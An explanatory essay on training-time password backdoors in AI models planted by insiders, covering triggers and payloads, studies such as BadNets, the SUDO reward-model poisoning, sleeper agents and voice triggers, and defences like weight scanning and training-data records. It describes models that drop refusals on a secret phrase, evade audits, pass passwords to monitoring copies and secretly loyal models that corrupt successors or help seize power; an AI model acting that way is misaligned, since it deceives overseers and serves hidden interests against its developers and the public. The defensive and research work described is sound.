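# Training-time backdoors that let an insider regain access to an AI model

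## What a model backdoor is and why a departing insider might want one

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen signal is present. Someone who helps train the model can add the rule, and if the signal is secret, the rule works like a private login. For example, an engineer who expects to lose their job at an AI company could train its next model to respond to a secret phrase by dropping its refusals. The company might then dismiss the engineer, disable their accounts, take back their laptop and release the model on schedule. Months later, the engineer could sign up as an ordinary customer, type the phrase and get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

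The engineer is imaginary, but the method requires only the training process that developers already use. A language model is a program that continues text, and its output depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts. During pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which show the model how to do things like answer questions or write code. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests. All of these stages change the same weights, so the safety rules aren't stored separately, and neither would be an extra rule that someone secretly added.

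The engineer's phrase is the trigger, and the payload is what the model does once the trigger appears. Here the payload is helpful-only behaviour, meaning the model obeys any request, as if the safety training had never happened. Because only the engineer knows the phrase, this is a password backdoor. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists this attack, along with passwords that would make the model serve someone's hidden interests, and names an AI company's employee as one possible attacker.

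An insider here means anyone with legitimate access to the training process, such as an engineer, a chief executive or a supplier's employee. This access matters because outsiders can reach only part of the process. In *AI Integrity*, a study of how to protect models from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that anyone can put poisoned data (examples meant to teach a model a hidden behaviour) on public websites and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training. They call this "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell whether the data will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The data for later stages is mostly private, so poisoning it usually requires an insider, who may also know how the filters work.

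### Why ordinary tests miss it

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. A backdoor is useful to its owner only if the attack success rate is high and clean accuracy doesn't fall, because a drop in accuracy would attract attention before anyone used the trigger.

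An early demonstration came from image recognition. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts the result if it scores well on images that the customer has held back. They trained road-sign readers that usually took a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and they tried three different stickers. (The idea is slightly older: *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a malicious payload in a neural network in 2013.)

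| Road-sign model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Attack success rate, stop signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | n/a |
| Backdoor, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoor, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoor, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The customer sees only the column for clean accuracy. By that measure the flower model is the best of the four, a fifth of a percentage point ahead of the model without a backdoor, yet it misclassifies nearly every stop sign that has a flower on it. The bomb model would have been easier to catch because its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked accuracy by type of sign would have seen that something was wrong, but not what the cause was.

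Language models can show the same pattern. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities, with a backdoor that made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested when a trigger phrase was present. A working backdoor had an attack success rate close to 1.00, so the payload appeared on nearly every prompt with the trigger. Clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor.

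A little arithmetic shows why the test score barely moves. Suppose that a share *p* of the test questions contains the trigger, and that the model gets every one of those questions wrong. Then

measured score = (1 − *p*) × clean accuracy.

A tester who does not know the phrase writes no questions that contain it, so *p* is zero and the score is the clean accuracy, 88%. If the phrase happened to appear in one question out of a thousand, the score would be 87.9%, a drop nobody would notice. Asking ten times as many questions of the same kind would not help, because *p* would stay the same. The tester would have to guess the phrase, which is hard if it was chosen well.

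### Two precedents from ordinary software

Programmers have known about hidden logins for half a century. Ken Thompson (1984) described one in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He had built it for Unix, the operating system he helped create, and put it in the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. When the compiler processed the Unix login program, it inserted an extra check so that the finished program would accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew.

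Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this quickly, so Thompson added a second piece. The altered compiler also detected its own source code, and whenever somebody used it to build a new compiler, it inserted both alterations again. Thompson could then delete the suspicious lines from the source, and the backdoor would remain in the binary and pass to each new compiler "with no trace in source anywhere".

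Thompson actually built the backdoored compiler. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that runs his original files, dates them to 1974 or 1975 and traces the compiler to one other group at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked. That group noticed something odd because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. They eventually got back to a clean version but, by Thompson's account, never worked out what they had found.

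Davis Lu's case is less ingenious, but his motive is much closer to the departing engineer's. The US Justice Department described the case in an August 2025 press release, *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. Lu was a software developer at a company headquartered in Ohio, where a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to its systems. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and stopped people logging in. He also wrote a logic bomb, code that waits for a condition before it acts, to lock out all users if his own account was disabled. On 9 September the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and the code activated, affecting thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and the court sentenced him that August to four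 years in prison.

Thompson's compiler would have let him log in as any user even after he lost all his own accounts, as long as the altered login program remained in use. Lu's code only did damage, locking everyone else out without letting Lu back in. The engineer with the private phrase has a grievance similar to Lu's but wants the kind of access Thompson's compiler gave. A logic bomb like Lu's also goes off just as someone leaves, so investigators know where to start, whereas a hidden login does nothing until its owner comes back to use it.

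### Why nobody can read the rule as code

Lu's code was very easy to read. He named the kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's register of user accounts. Thompson's backdoor was far better hidden, but it also consisted of instructions, so a patient expert could have disassembled the binary and followed them one by one.

A backdoor in a model's weights has no lines of code to read. Microsoft, in a February 2026 post about scanning models for backdoors, describes weights as large tables of numbers, and a backdoor as a learned instruction to do a certain thing when a certain phrase appears. That describes the behaviour, but nobody wrote the instruction down, and no single entry in the tables contains it. To produce an answer, a computer turns the input into numbers and passes them through one table after another, and most of the tables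 help process every input, harmless or not. Teaching the model a new rule changes many entries slightly, and the rule is the combined effect of those changes. This is why Banerjee and Aarne expect tampering with a model to be harder to deal with than tampering with software, where security tools can flag a modified piece of code.

One of Khilar's experiments illustrates how diffuse the rule can be. Khilar compared a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model and could often identify a fragment of the trigger phrase from the differences. Khilar then reset all the weights examined in that search to their original values. This should have removed the backdoor if those weights contained the rule, but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Further tests on a model with 32 layers (the successive stages of its calculation) found no run of four layers that the backdoor needed,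 although it did need the first eight. The experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights and one artificial task, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large commercial model. They do show that someone can find a trace of a rule in the weights without finding the rule itself, which rarely happens in ordinary code with a named function such as "IsDLEnabledinAD".

### What the insider gains over a stolen copy or a spare account

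People who want to keep access to a model after leaving have simpler options, such as copying the weights. In information security terms, Banerjee and Aarne class theft of the weights as a failure of confidentiality, because a secret has got out, and a backdoor as a failure of integrity, because the system is no longer what its owner believes it to be. A thief has complete control of the copy and can use it where the company sees nothing, but has to smuggle out a very large file, find the hardware to run it, and accept that it will go out of date. Someone with a password backdoor has to take only a phrase, and can then use the model through the same interface as customers, on computers the company pays for.

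A retained account, such as a login that the administrators forgot or a spare key that the engineer made in advance, is simpler still. A competent administrator can find and cancel it by checking the list of accounts or keys, but no such list would show a password backdoor. The engineer's new customer account is genuine and has no special privileges, and closing it would achieve little because the phrase works just as well from another account.

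The engineer might instead tamper with the software around the model, for example by making the server skip its safety filter for one customer. This is a conventional software backdoor, like Thompson's and Lu's. Microsoft leaves such backdoors to traditional software security and malware scanning, even when an attacker hides a malicious program in the model's own files. Reviewers can compare the code with earlier versions, and a company can remove the backdoor by installing the same weights behind clean software. Reinstalling the weights would not remove a rule contained in the weights themselves.

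The backdoor gives the engineer access only to the model. It doesn't provide customer records, source code or a copy of the weights unless the model can retrieve and output them. Its value to the engineer depends on what the model can do and how much of that its safeguards normally block.

Banerjee and Aarne say that people who might plant a backdoor include recruits of foreign intelligence services and people with ideological aims or personal grievances. They judge an attack by insiders moderately likely, but less likely than one by a state, partly because a culprit would risk prosecution. They note that nobody in the United States has yet tested the main computer-crime statute against an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model, so it is not entirely clear how the law would apply. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and also about junior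 staff, who handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice. Any of these people who were about to leave would have to put the backdoor in the model before their access ended.

The public record contains nothing quite like the engineer's case. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, found that the documented insider incidents in AI were mostly thefts of code and trade secrets. The closest to tampering was at ByteDance, where an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model, which is the kind of damage Lu did. They also wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Banerjee and Aarne would dispute this, because they count a 2025 episode in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public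 code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way past its safeguards. But Pliny was an outsider who later published an account of it. An insider with a private phrase would have strong reason to keep quiet, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how many there have been.

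## How a hidden login inside a model would work

A password backdoor gives a model two ways of behaving and a test that decides between them. If *x* is everything the model receives and *T*(*x*) is the test for the trigger, the rule is

output = ordinary answer to *x*, if *T*(*x*) = 0

output = payload, if *T*(*x*) = 1.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition of a backdoor against safety training. The model's answers to harmful requests should be harmful when the trigger is present, and otherwise stay close to those of a model trained on clean data.

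A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so a hidden login can't detect its trigger phrase with perfect reliability. Training can only make the payload very likely when the phrase is present and very unlikely when it is absent. If the model misses the phrase, the insider gets a refusal and can try again, so a fair number of misses is acceptable. False alarms must be very rare, because a customer who gets the payload without typing the phrase may report it, and the company may then investigate.

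### From the phrase to the answer

A model with a hidden login has to recognise a login phrase using the same layers that process all other text, then switch its behaviour and carry out the request. It has no stored record to compare the phrase with, as an ordinary login page does.

The clearest view of these stages comes from a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a French and English model with eight billion weights. During pre-training, its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced how this happens in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). They ran the model on English text followed by the trigger, then ran it again with the trigger replaced by noise. They then copied the activity of one component at a time from the first run into the second to find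 which components brought the French back.

The model recognized the three words early, in layers 3 to 7 of 32. It split them into nine fragments, called tokens. Attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, combined the tokens at the last position, where the model predicts what comes next. Many heads contributed, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. Khilar's much smaller backdoored model also depended on its early layers.

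The signal stayed at that last position for most of the remaining layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to tell French from English, and the probes classified the activity as English through much of the middle of the network. But overwriting the last position at any layer prevented the switch to French, so the signal was there in a form that did not look like French. The overwriting is better evidence than the probes, because in many of those layers even ordinary French had no stable pattern to compare against. The final layer then turned the signal into French words, and one component there accounted for about 63% of the measured effect.

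After the switch, the model writes French as well as it does in any other French text. Gaperon-8B also has a trigger for German, but those measurements were too noisy to interpret, probably because the model was trained on very little German. This suggests that this type of backdoor redirects an ability the model already has rather than adding a new one. Safety training seems to leave many harmful abilities in place for a backdoor to redirect. Guo and colleagues asked safety-trained models the same harmful questions many times and found that harmful answers became more common with repetition. They conclude that safety training suppresses such answers without removing them. If they are right, the engineer's phrase would unlock whatever the model already knows, but it could not make a weak model competent.

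Kulumba and colleagues studied only one model and one fixed phrase. They warn that a backdoor that produces harmful answers, or one that comes from fine-tuning, may work differently inside the model.

### What the login could unlock

The payload can be something other than obedience. Tom Davidson's January 2026 research note for Forethought, offered as rough work for discussion, describes the three attacks that worry him most.

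| Attack | What activates it | What the model then does | What someone who has lost access gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password for helpful-only behaviour | The secret phrase | Obeys the instructions that follow | An assistant that refuses nothing |
| Password for a secret loyalty | The secret phrase | Pursues a hidden goal | An agent that works for them unsupervised |
| Secret loyalty without a password | Nothing, because it is always active | Pursues a hidden goal all the time | Influence without ever logging in |

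The engineer's phrase is a helpful-only password. Its owner has to supply the plan and make each request, and the model contributes only its skill. Davidson finds a password like this a lot less worrying than either kind of secret loyalty, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. One likely reason is that the rule is simple. Without the phrase, the model has no hidden goal to pursue or conceal, so an auditor who questions it has very little to find.

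A helpful-only password could also give an insider more than private use of a model without safeguards. Companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, and if the monitor runs on the same backdoored weights, the password could work on it too. In the most extreme scenario Davidson considers, copies of the model pass the password to one another until many of the company's internal copies are helping with the attack.

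A password for a secret loyalty makes the model pursue a goal, such as advancing a particular person's interests, and the model works out the steps. In Davidson's scenario, an insider puts the password in the company's code or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Copies of the model that read the password spread it to the copies they work with, and together they tamper with the training of later models so that those models are loyal without a password. A person who has already left the company cannot edit the code or the system prompt, so they would need an accomplice or some other way to get text to the company's internal copies.

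A loyalty without a password removes that difficulty, since its beneficiary has no secret to type or lose. But it isn't really a login, because the beneficiary cannot ask for anything in particular or tell the model to stop, and has to rely on it to determine when to act and when to behave normally. This requires a far more capable model than recognising a phrase does. Davidson thinks all three attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because they could then corrupt their own successors. A helpful-only password could do smaller kinds of harm well before that, since it requires only a model with dangerous knowledge.

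### The universal password of 2023 and its successors

Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave the closest early demonstration of a helpful-only password in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their trigger was the word "SUDO", after the Unix command that runs an instruction with an administrator's rights. Adding it to any harmful request was meant to make the model answer.

Rando and Tramèr attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training. In this method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the less harmful one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr imagined a dishonest annotator who adds the secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the less harmful one. They simulated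 this by altering an existing set of human ratings.

Poisoning only 0.5% of the ratings cut the reward model's accuracy at picking out the harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, which is worse than chance. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself was much harder and took about 5% of the ratings, for models of both 7 and 13 billion weights. At that level, the trigger word worked even on topics the poisoned data had not covered, and answers to prompts without it stayed as harmless as before. A backdoor limited to one topic, murder, needed only 3% but had little effect on other topics.

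Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the ratings might be impractical in real life. That seems right for their attacker, an annotator who would have to supply that many ratings without anyone checking them. An insider who can edit the whole dataset does not face that limit. The more important result for the engineer is that one secret word could switch off refusals in general without changing the model's public behaviour.

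*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that the same researchers and others ran in 2024. They gave each of five models a different secret string and challenged teams to find strings that had the same effect. One contestant recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another model's string except for its final exclamation mark. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, a different team found a string that produced even more harmful answers than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. That happened only once, and the organisers had poisoned a quarter of the data to make the backdoors strong. Still, it means that people who don't know the planted string may be able to use the backdoor.

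Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, then produced a similar backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Rando and Tramèr had failed to get a backdoor that carried over to new topics from ordinary fine-tuning alone, probably partly because of their models and data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training afterwards. A backdoor planted early might not, because in work that Reese and colleagues summarise, backdoors planted in pre-training to bypass refusals lasted less well than other kinds.

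The newest results concern a training method now standard for reasoning models, in which the model practises on tasks such as mathematics problems and a program checks its answers. Guo and colleagues poisoned about 2% of the data for this stage in five open models. With the trigger present, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 76% of harmful requests, compared with 9% to 25% for the original models. Without it, their safety scores were within one point of those of models given the same training on clean data. The trigger was a long block of instructions and examples, which is less convenient than a single word. It also failed on 24% to 40% of harmful requests, which would inconvenience an insider but not expose them.

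### Phrases, dates and voices

All these experiments used text that someone has to type. A phrase makes a good login because its owner can keep it short and decide when to use it, though anyone else who learns it can use it too. Rando and Tramèr corrupted their reward model just as well with a single character as with a long made-up word.

Backdoors differ in how exactly the user must type the trigger. When Souly and colleagues tried triggers that looked similar to the real one, their models mostly kept refusing. Gaperon-8B's trigger, a sequence of three Latin words, allows more variation. It worked 98.9% of the time in the planted order, 69.8% when the words were fully reversed, and about 96% in the other four orders. It mostly failed when the fragments inside the words were mixed up. Allowing different word orders reduces secrecy only a little. Someone guessing three words from a vocabulary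 of 50,000 faces 125 trillion combinations if the order matters, and still about 21 trillion if any order works.

A date or a situation can also serve as the trigger. The best-known example is the "sleeper agent" models, which Reese and colleagues describe as behaving well when the prompt indicated the year was 2023 and inserting flaws into code when it indicated 2024. A date trigger requires nobody to type anything, which would suit a saboteur like Davis Lu, whose code activated when the company put him on leave. But it would be a poor login because it would activate the backdoor for every customer, not only the insider who planted it.

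Triggers based on a situation have a similar drawback and seem harder for a model to learn. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician when a user showed certain extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it should have, at each of three model sizes, compared with nearly 100% for a fixed trigger trained under matched conditions.

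A backdoor's trigger can also be specific to one person, such as their voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, a chosen speaker's ordinary speech activates the backdoor, whatever the words. The researchers trained speech models to replace that speaker's words with a fixed sentence and to transcribe everyone else normally. For their main target, the actor Judi Dench, two minutes of real recordings supplemented with cloned speech were enough. On new recordings of Dench, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time in one model, Whisper-medium, and 97.0% in another, Parakeet. For four other actors, tested on Whisper-medium, the averages ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. Because the trigger is the speaker's voice, a written transcript would not reveal it.

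The speakers in this study are the victims of an attacker, possibly a malicious insider, who wants the system to act against them when they speak. Nobody in the study uses their own voice to get back into a model, so a voice login for a departing employee is an inference from these results. The inference is fairly natural, since the employee could record as much of their own speech as they liked and would have no phrase to remember or leak.

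The measurements also show why the employee might prefer a phrase to a voice. False alarms were rare with random speakers, but among the voices most similar to that of the actor Naomi Watts, Whisper-medium produced the payload for 10.9% of clips. Telephone-quality sound cut the success rate for Dench from 90.2% to 53.2%. Trying again would do little for an employee with a bad copy of the model, because the telephone result varied so much between the three training runs that the backdoor must have worked almost every time in one and hardly ever in another. A voice would also make the former employee an obvious suspect if investigators found the backdoor, whereas with a phrase they would still have to work out who had chosen it.

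### What the login still requires

Any trigger has to reach the model intact, and a public chatbot or a paid programming interface will usually deliver it. The trigger's owner can't use it on a model that the company keeps for internal use unless outside text somehow reaches that model. The model's answer also has to get back to the owner. Many companies run separate output filters that can block a dangerous answer even after the model produces it, so Davidson counts help with tricking those filters as part of the helpful-only attack.

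The copy of the model that the insider reaches through the channel must contain the backdoor. Developers train many candidate versions and release few of them, so an insider may tamper with one that never reaches customers. The company may also retire the model a year later, or train it further before release. Further training on clean recordings cut the voice backdoor in Whisper-medium to 2.3% or less, although a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, kept much of it in some tests. If the weights are published, anyone who downloads the backdoored model can keep it for good. But they can also retrain their copy to stop refusing, so the password is useful mainly on computers that somebody else controls.

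What a backdoor can do depends partly on what the model is allowed to do. The payload in a plain chatbot is text, but Reese and colleagues point out that it can be an action in an agent, a system that lets a model use tools such as a web browser or a payment service. *You Are the Trigger* tested this with a backdoored speech model, which inserted an order to transfer $5,000 in 93% of Dench's transcripts. A second, unaltered AI agent then read the transcripts. Depending on the agent, between 48% and 82% of the transcripts containing the order led to a transfer, or roughly 45% to 77% of all Dench's transcripts. The transfers were possible only because the researchers had given the agent a tool for making them in a simulated environment.

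The engineer who comes back as a customer could do much less. An agent running in the engineer's new account can open only the engineer's own files and spend only the engineer's own money, even if the phrase stops it from refusing requests. To do more, the engineer would have to get the phrase to a copy of the model that is working for someone with broader permissions.

The phrase also does not reopen the engineer's old company accounts. It would help with those only if a copy of the model already held credentials for the company's systems and the engineer could talk to that copy.

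## Three views of the threat and how to defend against it

Researchers who study model backdoors disagree about where a company should put its effort. Some want to test the finished model and keep monitoring it, because they think a backdoor leaves traces that a careful search can find. Others expect such searches to fail against a well-chosen password, and want to stop the insider during training. A third group thinks a password that only removes refusals is a fairly minor danger, and that companies should worry more about models with a hidden allegiance.

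### Testing the model and watching it in use

The case for testing starts from the fact that a backdoored model must recognise a trigger phrase and then behave differently, so its weights can't be identical to those of a clean model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduces a scanner for models with downloadable weights, examines whether backdoored models differ from clean ones in a systematic way. It also examines whether someone who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can use that difference to recover the trigger without raising many false alarms.

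They think the answer to the first question is yes. In the models they examined, the attention heads processed the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which they don't do with ordinary words. The models also tended to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor, and the researchers could get them to repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Partial or corrupted versions of the trigger often worked too, so a searcher may not need the exact phrase. However, the models that Souly and colleagues trained mostly kept refusing when the phrase was slightly wrong.

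*SCOUT* (2025), a defence for models that sort text into categories, relies on a similar idea. It assumes that a trigger pushes the model towards the attacker's chosen category more strongly and consistently than ordinary words do, however natural the trigger looks. The influence of a word on one text is

influence = score for the category with the word − score with the word removed.

The method averages this over the examples that contain the word and flags the words with the highest averages as possible triggers. This works only if some of the examples contain the trigger, so SCOUT searches the training data. A company using SCOUT therefore needs an unaltered copy of that data, but an insider may have had the chance to tamper with it.

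Khilar's method recovered fragments of trigger phrases from fine-tuned weights without running the suspect model. It relies on the idea that training a model to respond to one phrase changes the weights that process that phrase more than harmless fine-tuning would. An examiner needs only the original model and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions for comparison, with no examples of poisoned data and no prior reason to suspect a backdoor.

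This kind of inspection has limits. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker can build certain neural networks with backdoors that no efficient examiner could detect, even with access to all the weights. One of the proofs holds against an examiner with unlimited computing power. But they all assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. For backdoors that come from poisoned data, Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that favours the defender. The model has to learn from examples to recognise a password. If the recogniser is too hard to learn, the training fails, and if it is easy enough to learn, someone who has the weights can reconstruct it.

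If Kaneko is right, the proofs shouldn't much worry a company whose insiders can only add training examples. They might matter more if an insider can replace the weights outright, although the networks they cover either are much simpler than a large language model or process images.

Advocates of testing also rely on repetition. If each check has an independent chance *q* of exposing the backdoor, the chance that at least one of *n* checks exposes it is

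1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A check that works one time in ten would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. Twenty sets of ordinary questions are not independent, so repetition helps much more when the checks are of different kinds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests of both the model's behaviour and its internals at every checkpoint (each copy the company saves during training). Testing every checkpoint might also reveal when the tampering happened. If a suspicious change first appears between two checkpoints, investigators can start with the people who had access between those dates.

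The testers have another advantage once the engineer leaves, because the engineer can no longer alter the company's copy of the model, while the company can examine it with scanners developed later. Khilar found that an attacker who knows the scanning method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, but it is much harder to prepare for a method that hasn't been invented yet.

The engineer also has to use the phrase at some point, which gives the company a chance to catch the backdoor in operation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that signaled when "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave, including probes trained without the trigger. It also cautions that the signal may look different in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained against a known probe.

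Microsoft presents its backdoor scanner as one component of a larger defence, and claims only that "a repeatable and auditable approach can materially reduce the likelihood and impact" of harmful behaviour. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less well when responses are open-ended. A password that switches a model into a helpful-only mode produces open-ended responses, because they depend on what the password's owner asks for.

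### Securing the training process

The argument for concentrating defenses on training is that a later search may come too late, because a private trigger phrase leaves so little to find. According to three formal analyses cited by Khilar, a backdoor is easier to detect when the model misbehaves often, the trigger stands out from ordinary text, and the examiner has plenty of resources. A model with a private trigger phrase hardly ever misbehaves. But the insider had to plant the backdoor by doing something on the company's own computers, such as adding data or replacing a file. A good record of that act could expose the backdoor without anyone having to guess the phrase.

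Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies this reasoning to the most powerful insiders. In its central example, the chief executive of an AI company replaces employees with AI systems that obey no one else. These systems train the next generation of models to be secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Eventually armed forces buy military systems that these models designed, and the systems seize power on the executive's behalf. Coups normally need many human accomplices, any of whom might refuse or talk, but this one needs almost none.

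Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that tests would stop this. By the time an army inspects what it is buying, the loyalty may be several generations old, and the models may have put great effort into passing the inspection. The inspectors may also have weaker AI than the company, or no access to the weights and training data. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model, its training data, the training code and that code's change history. It also wants security that holds against senior executives, for example by dividing the work so that no single person controls all of it.

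An executive who can order a secret loyalty could also order the security team to stand down. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the protections, but points out that some, such as contract terms with a government, need another party's consent to change. It also expects many people to be opportunists, who might seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get the chance. That seems plausible for the engineer too. Someone who has just learned they are losing their job may plant a password if it takes an afternoon, but give up if it requires a colleague's approval.

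Sceptics could quote the coup report from April 2025, in which Forethought conceded that it would be "very difficult" to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the training required so much technical work. It expected this to get easier as AI systems took over AI research, since an executive could then have them do the work. The concession is about loyalties, though, and a simple password takes less work to plant. In his research note on data poisoning, Davidson calls the helpful-only password the easiest of his three attacks to carry out.

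Davidson's note describes three levels of security that an AI company might reach, and asks what a defender could do at each.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for an altered one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
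| Davidson's assessment | Defender has a strong advantage | Attacker is much better placed than under Plan A | Highest risk |
| Share of additional research effort he suggests | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

Plan A and Plan B differ in whether there is a record of the training data. With a record, the company can remove poisoned examples before training, or keep all the data and let auditors consult the record afterwards. Auditors who find the examples that taught the model a password may not have to guess it. If there is no record, auditors can examine only the finished model, and Davidson considers a password that activates a secret loyalty "very hard for audits to catch".

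A record helps only if somebody can recognise the poisoned data in it. Banerjee and Aarne describe recent attacks in which the poisoned data looks harmless, even to an automated judge given a description of the attack. Davidson allows for this by proposing that, under Plan A, one team of researchers attack a model while another defends it. The attackers would be given more and more power until they won, and the researchers would then look for the least burdensome extra protection that would stop them. One such protection is to keep the details of the data filters secret from most employees, so that an attacker cannot practise against the filters.

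Davidson's Plan B would give the defenders other advantages, such as more computing power than the attackers and the last chance to retrain the model. They could plant several passwords of their own and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it also stops responding to the attackers' unknown password. Or they could teach the model a master password that overrides all the others and include it in every conversation. He proposes both as experiments, and each depends on the model treating an unknown password like the ones the defenders planted. He expects Plan B to "ultimately be insufficient" and would use it only while a company builds the systems for Plan A.

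In January 2026 he suspected that the leading companies were still at Plan C. He puts little research effort into Plan C because better machine-learning techniques can't help a company that lets people swap its models. Such a company needs ordinary information security.

Lamerton and Roger reached a similar view of training data through experiments. Auditors who could only question a model rarely identified a narrow secret loyalty, even when they knew whom the model served. Lamerton and Roger concluded that monitoring the dataset should be "a primary line of defence".

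In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kwon and colleagues argue that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company admits to, such as an instruction in its model's published rules. They think a secret loyalty needs technical solutions because it is designed to escape all three.

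Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two dimensions Kwon and colleagues use to classify these models. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty applies, ranging from models that act only on a particular trigger to models that are always judging whether the moment is right. Action-space breadth is how much the model decides for itself, ranging from performing one action the attacker specified in advance to choosing whatever would help. A model that inserts one particular flaw into software when it reads a code word is narrow on both dimensions, while one that behaves like a spy, always looking for opportunities and choosing its own methods, is broad on both.

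The engineer's password doesn't fit this scheme very well. It has a narrow trigger and allows a wide range of actions, but the person typing it, not the model, chooses those actions. The difference matters for defence because Kwon and colleagues see the beneficiary as a loyalty's weak point. Auditors can list the governments, executives and others who might plausibly want a loyal model, then test whether the model favours any of them. They can't do this with a helpful-only password, because it works for anyone who types it.

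Kwon and colleagues advocate secure training, but they also want researchers to build models with known loyalties and measure how well existing defences detect them. If the defences did well, recording every piece of training data would be less urgent.

### The password as the lesser danger

Davidson also gives the main argument for worrying less about the engineer's kind of backdoor. He ranks a helpful-only password well below a secret loyalty, and his scenarios suggest why. A secretly loyal model could tamper with its successors on its own initiative. An insider with a helpful-only password first has to use the unlocked model to attack the training process, perhaps by hacking in to add data that the company doesn't track, and give later models a secret loyalty. Only then do those later models seize power. The insider has to stay involved and avoid getting caught throughout.

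Banerjee and Aarne count a phrase that bypasses a model's safeguards as a "basic backdoor", and reserve "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that schemes on someone's behalf without needing a particular trigger. By this definition the engineer's model has no secret loyalty, because it doesn't favour anyone. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most severe threat in the long term, but they judged in 2026 that models were not yet capable of that kind of scheming. They are concerned about basic backdoors because these are already feasible.

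There may also be easier ways to do serious damage. Davidson thinks that if a company doesn't prevent swaps, the easiest route to a secretly loyal model is probably to fine-tune or prompt a separate copy and substitute it for the deployed one. The altered copy would never have been audited, so nothing in it would need to be hidden from auditors. This is a good reason to control which models are deployed, but a weaker reason to dismiss passwords. An insider who wanted a hidden login could swap in a model with a password instead of doing the slow and uncertain work of poisoning the main training run.

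A password is also of little use to many of the people best placed to plant one. The coup report notes that employees of AI companies already have access to helpful-only models for their work. The password becomes valuable when an employee leaves or the company gives fewer people access to these models. Forethought expects companies to restrict access as models become more dangerous, which would make a password more attractive to current employees.

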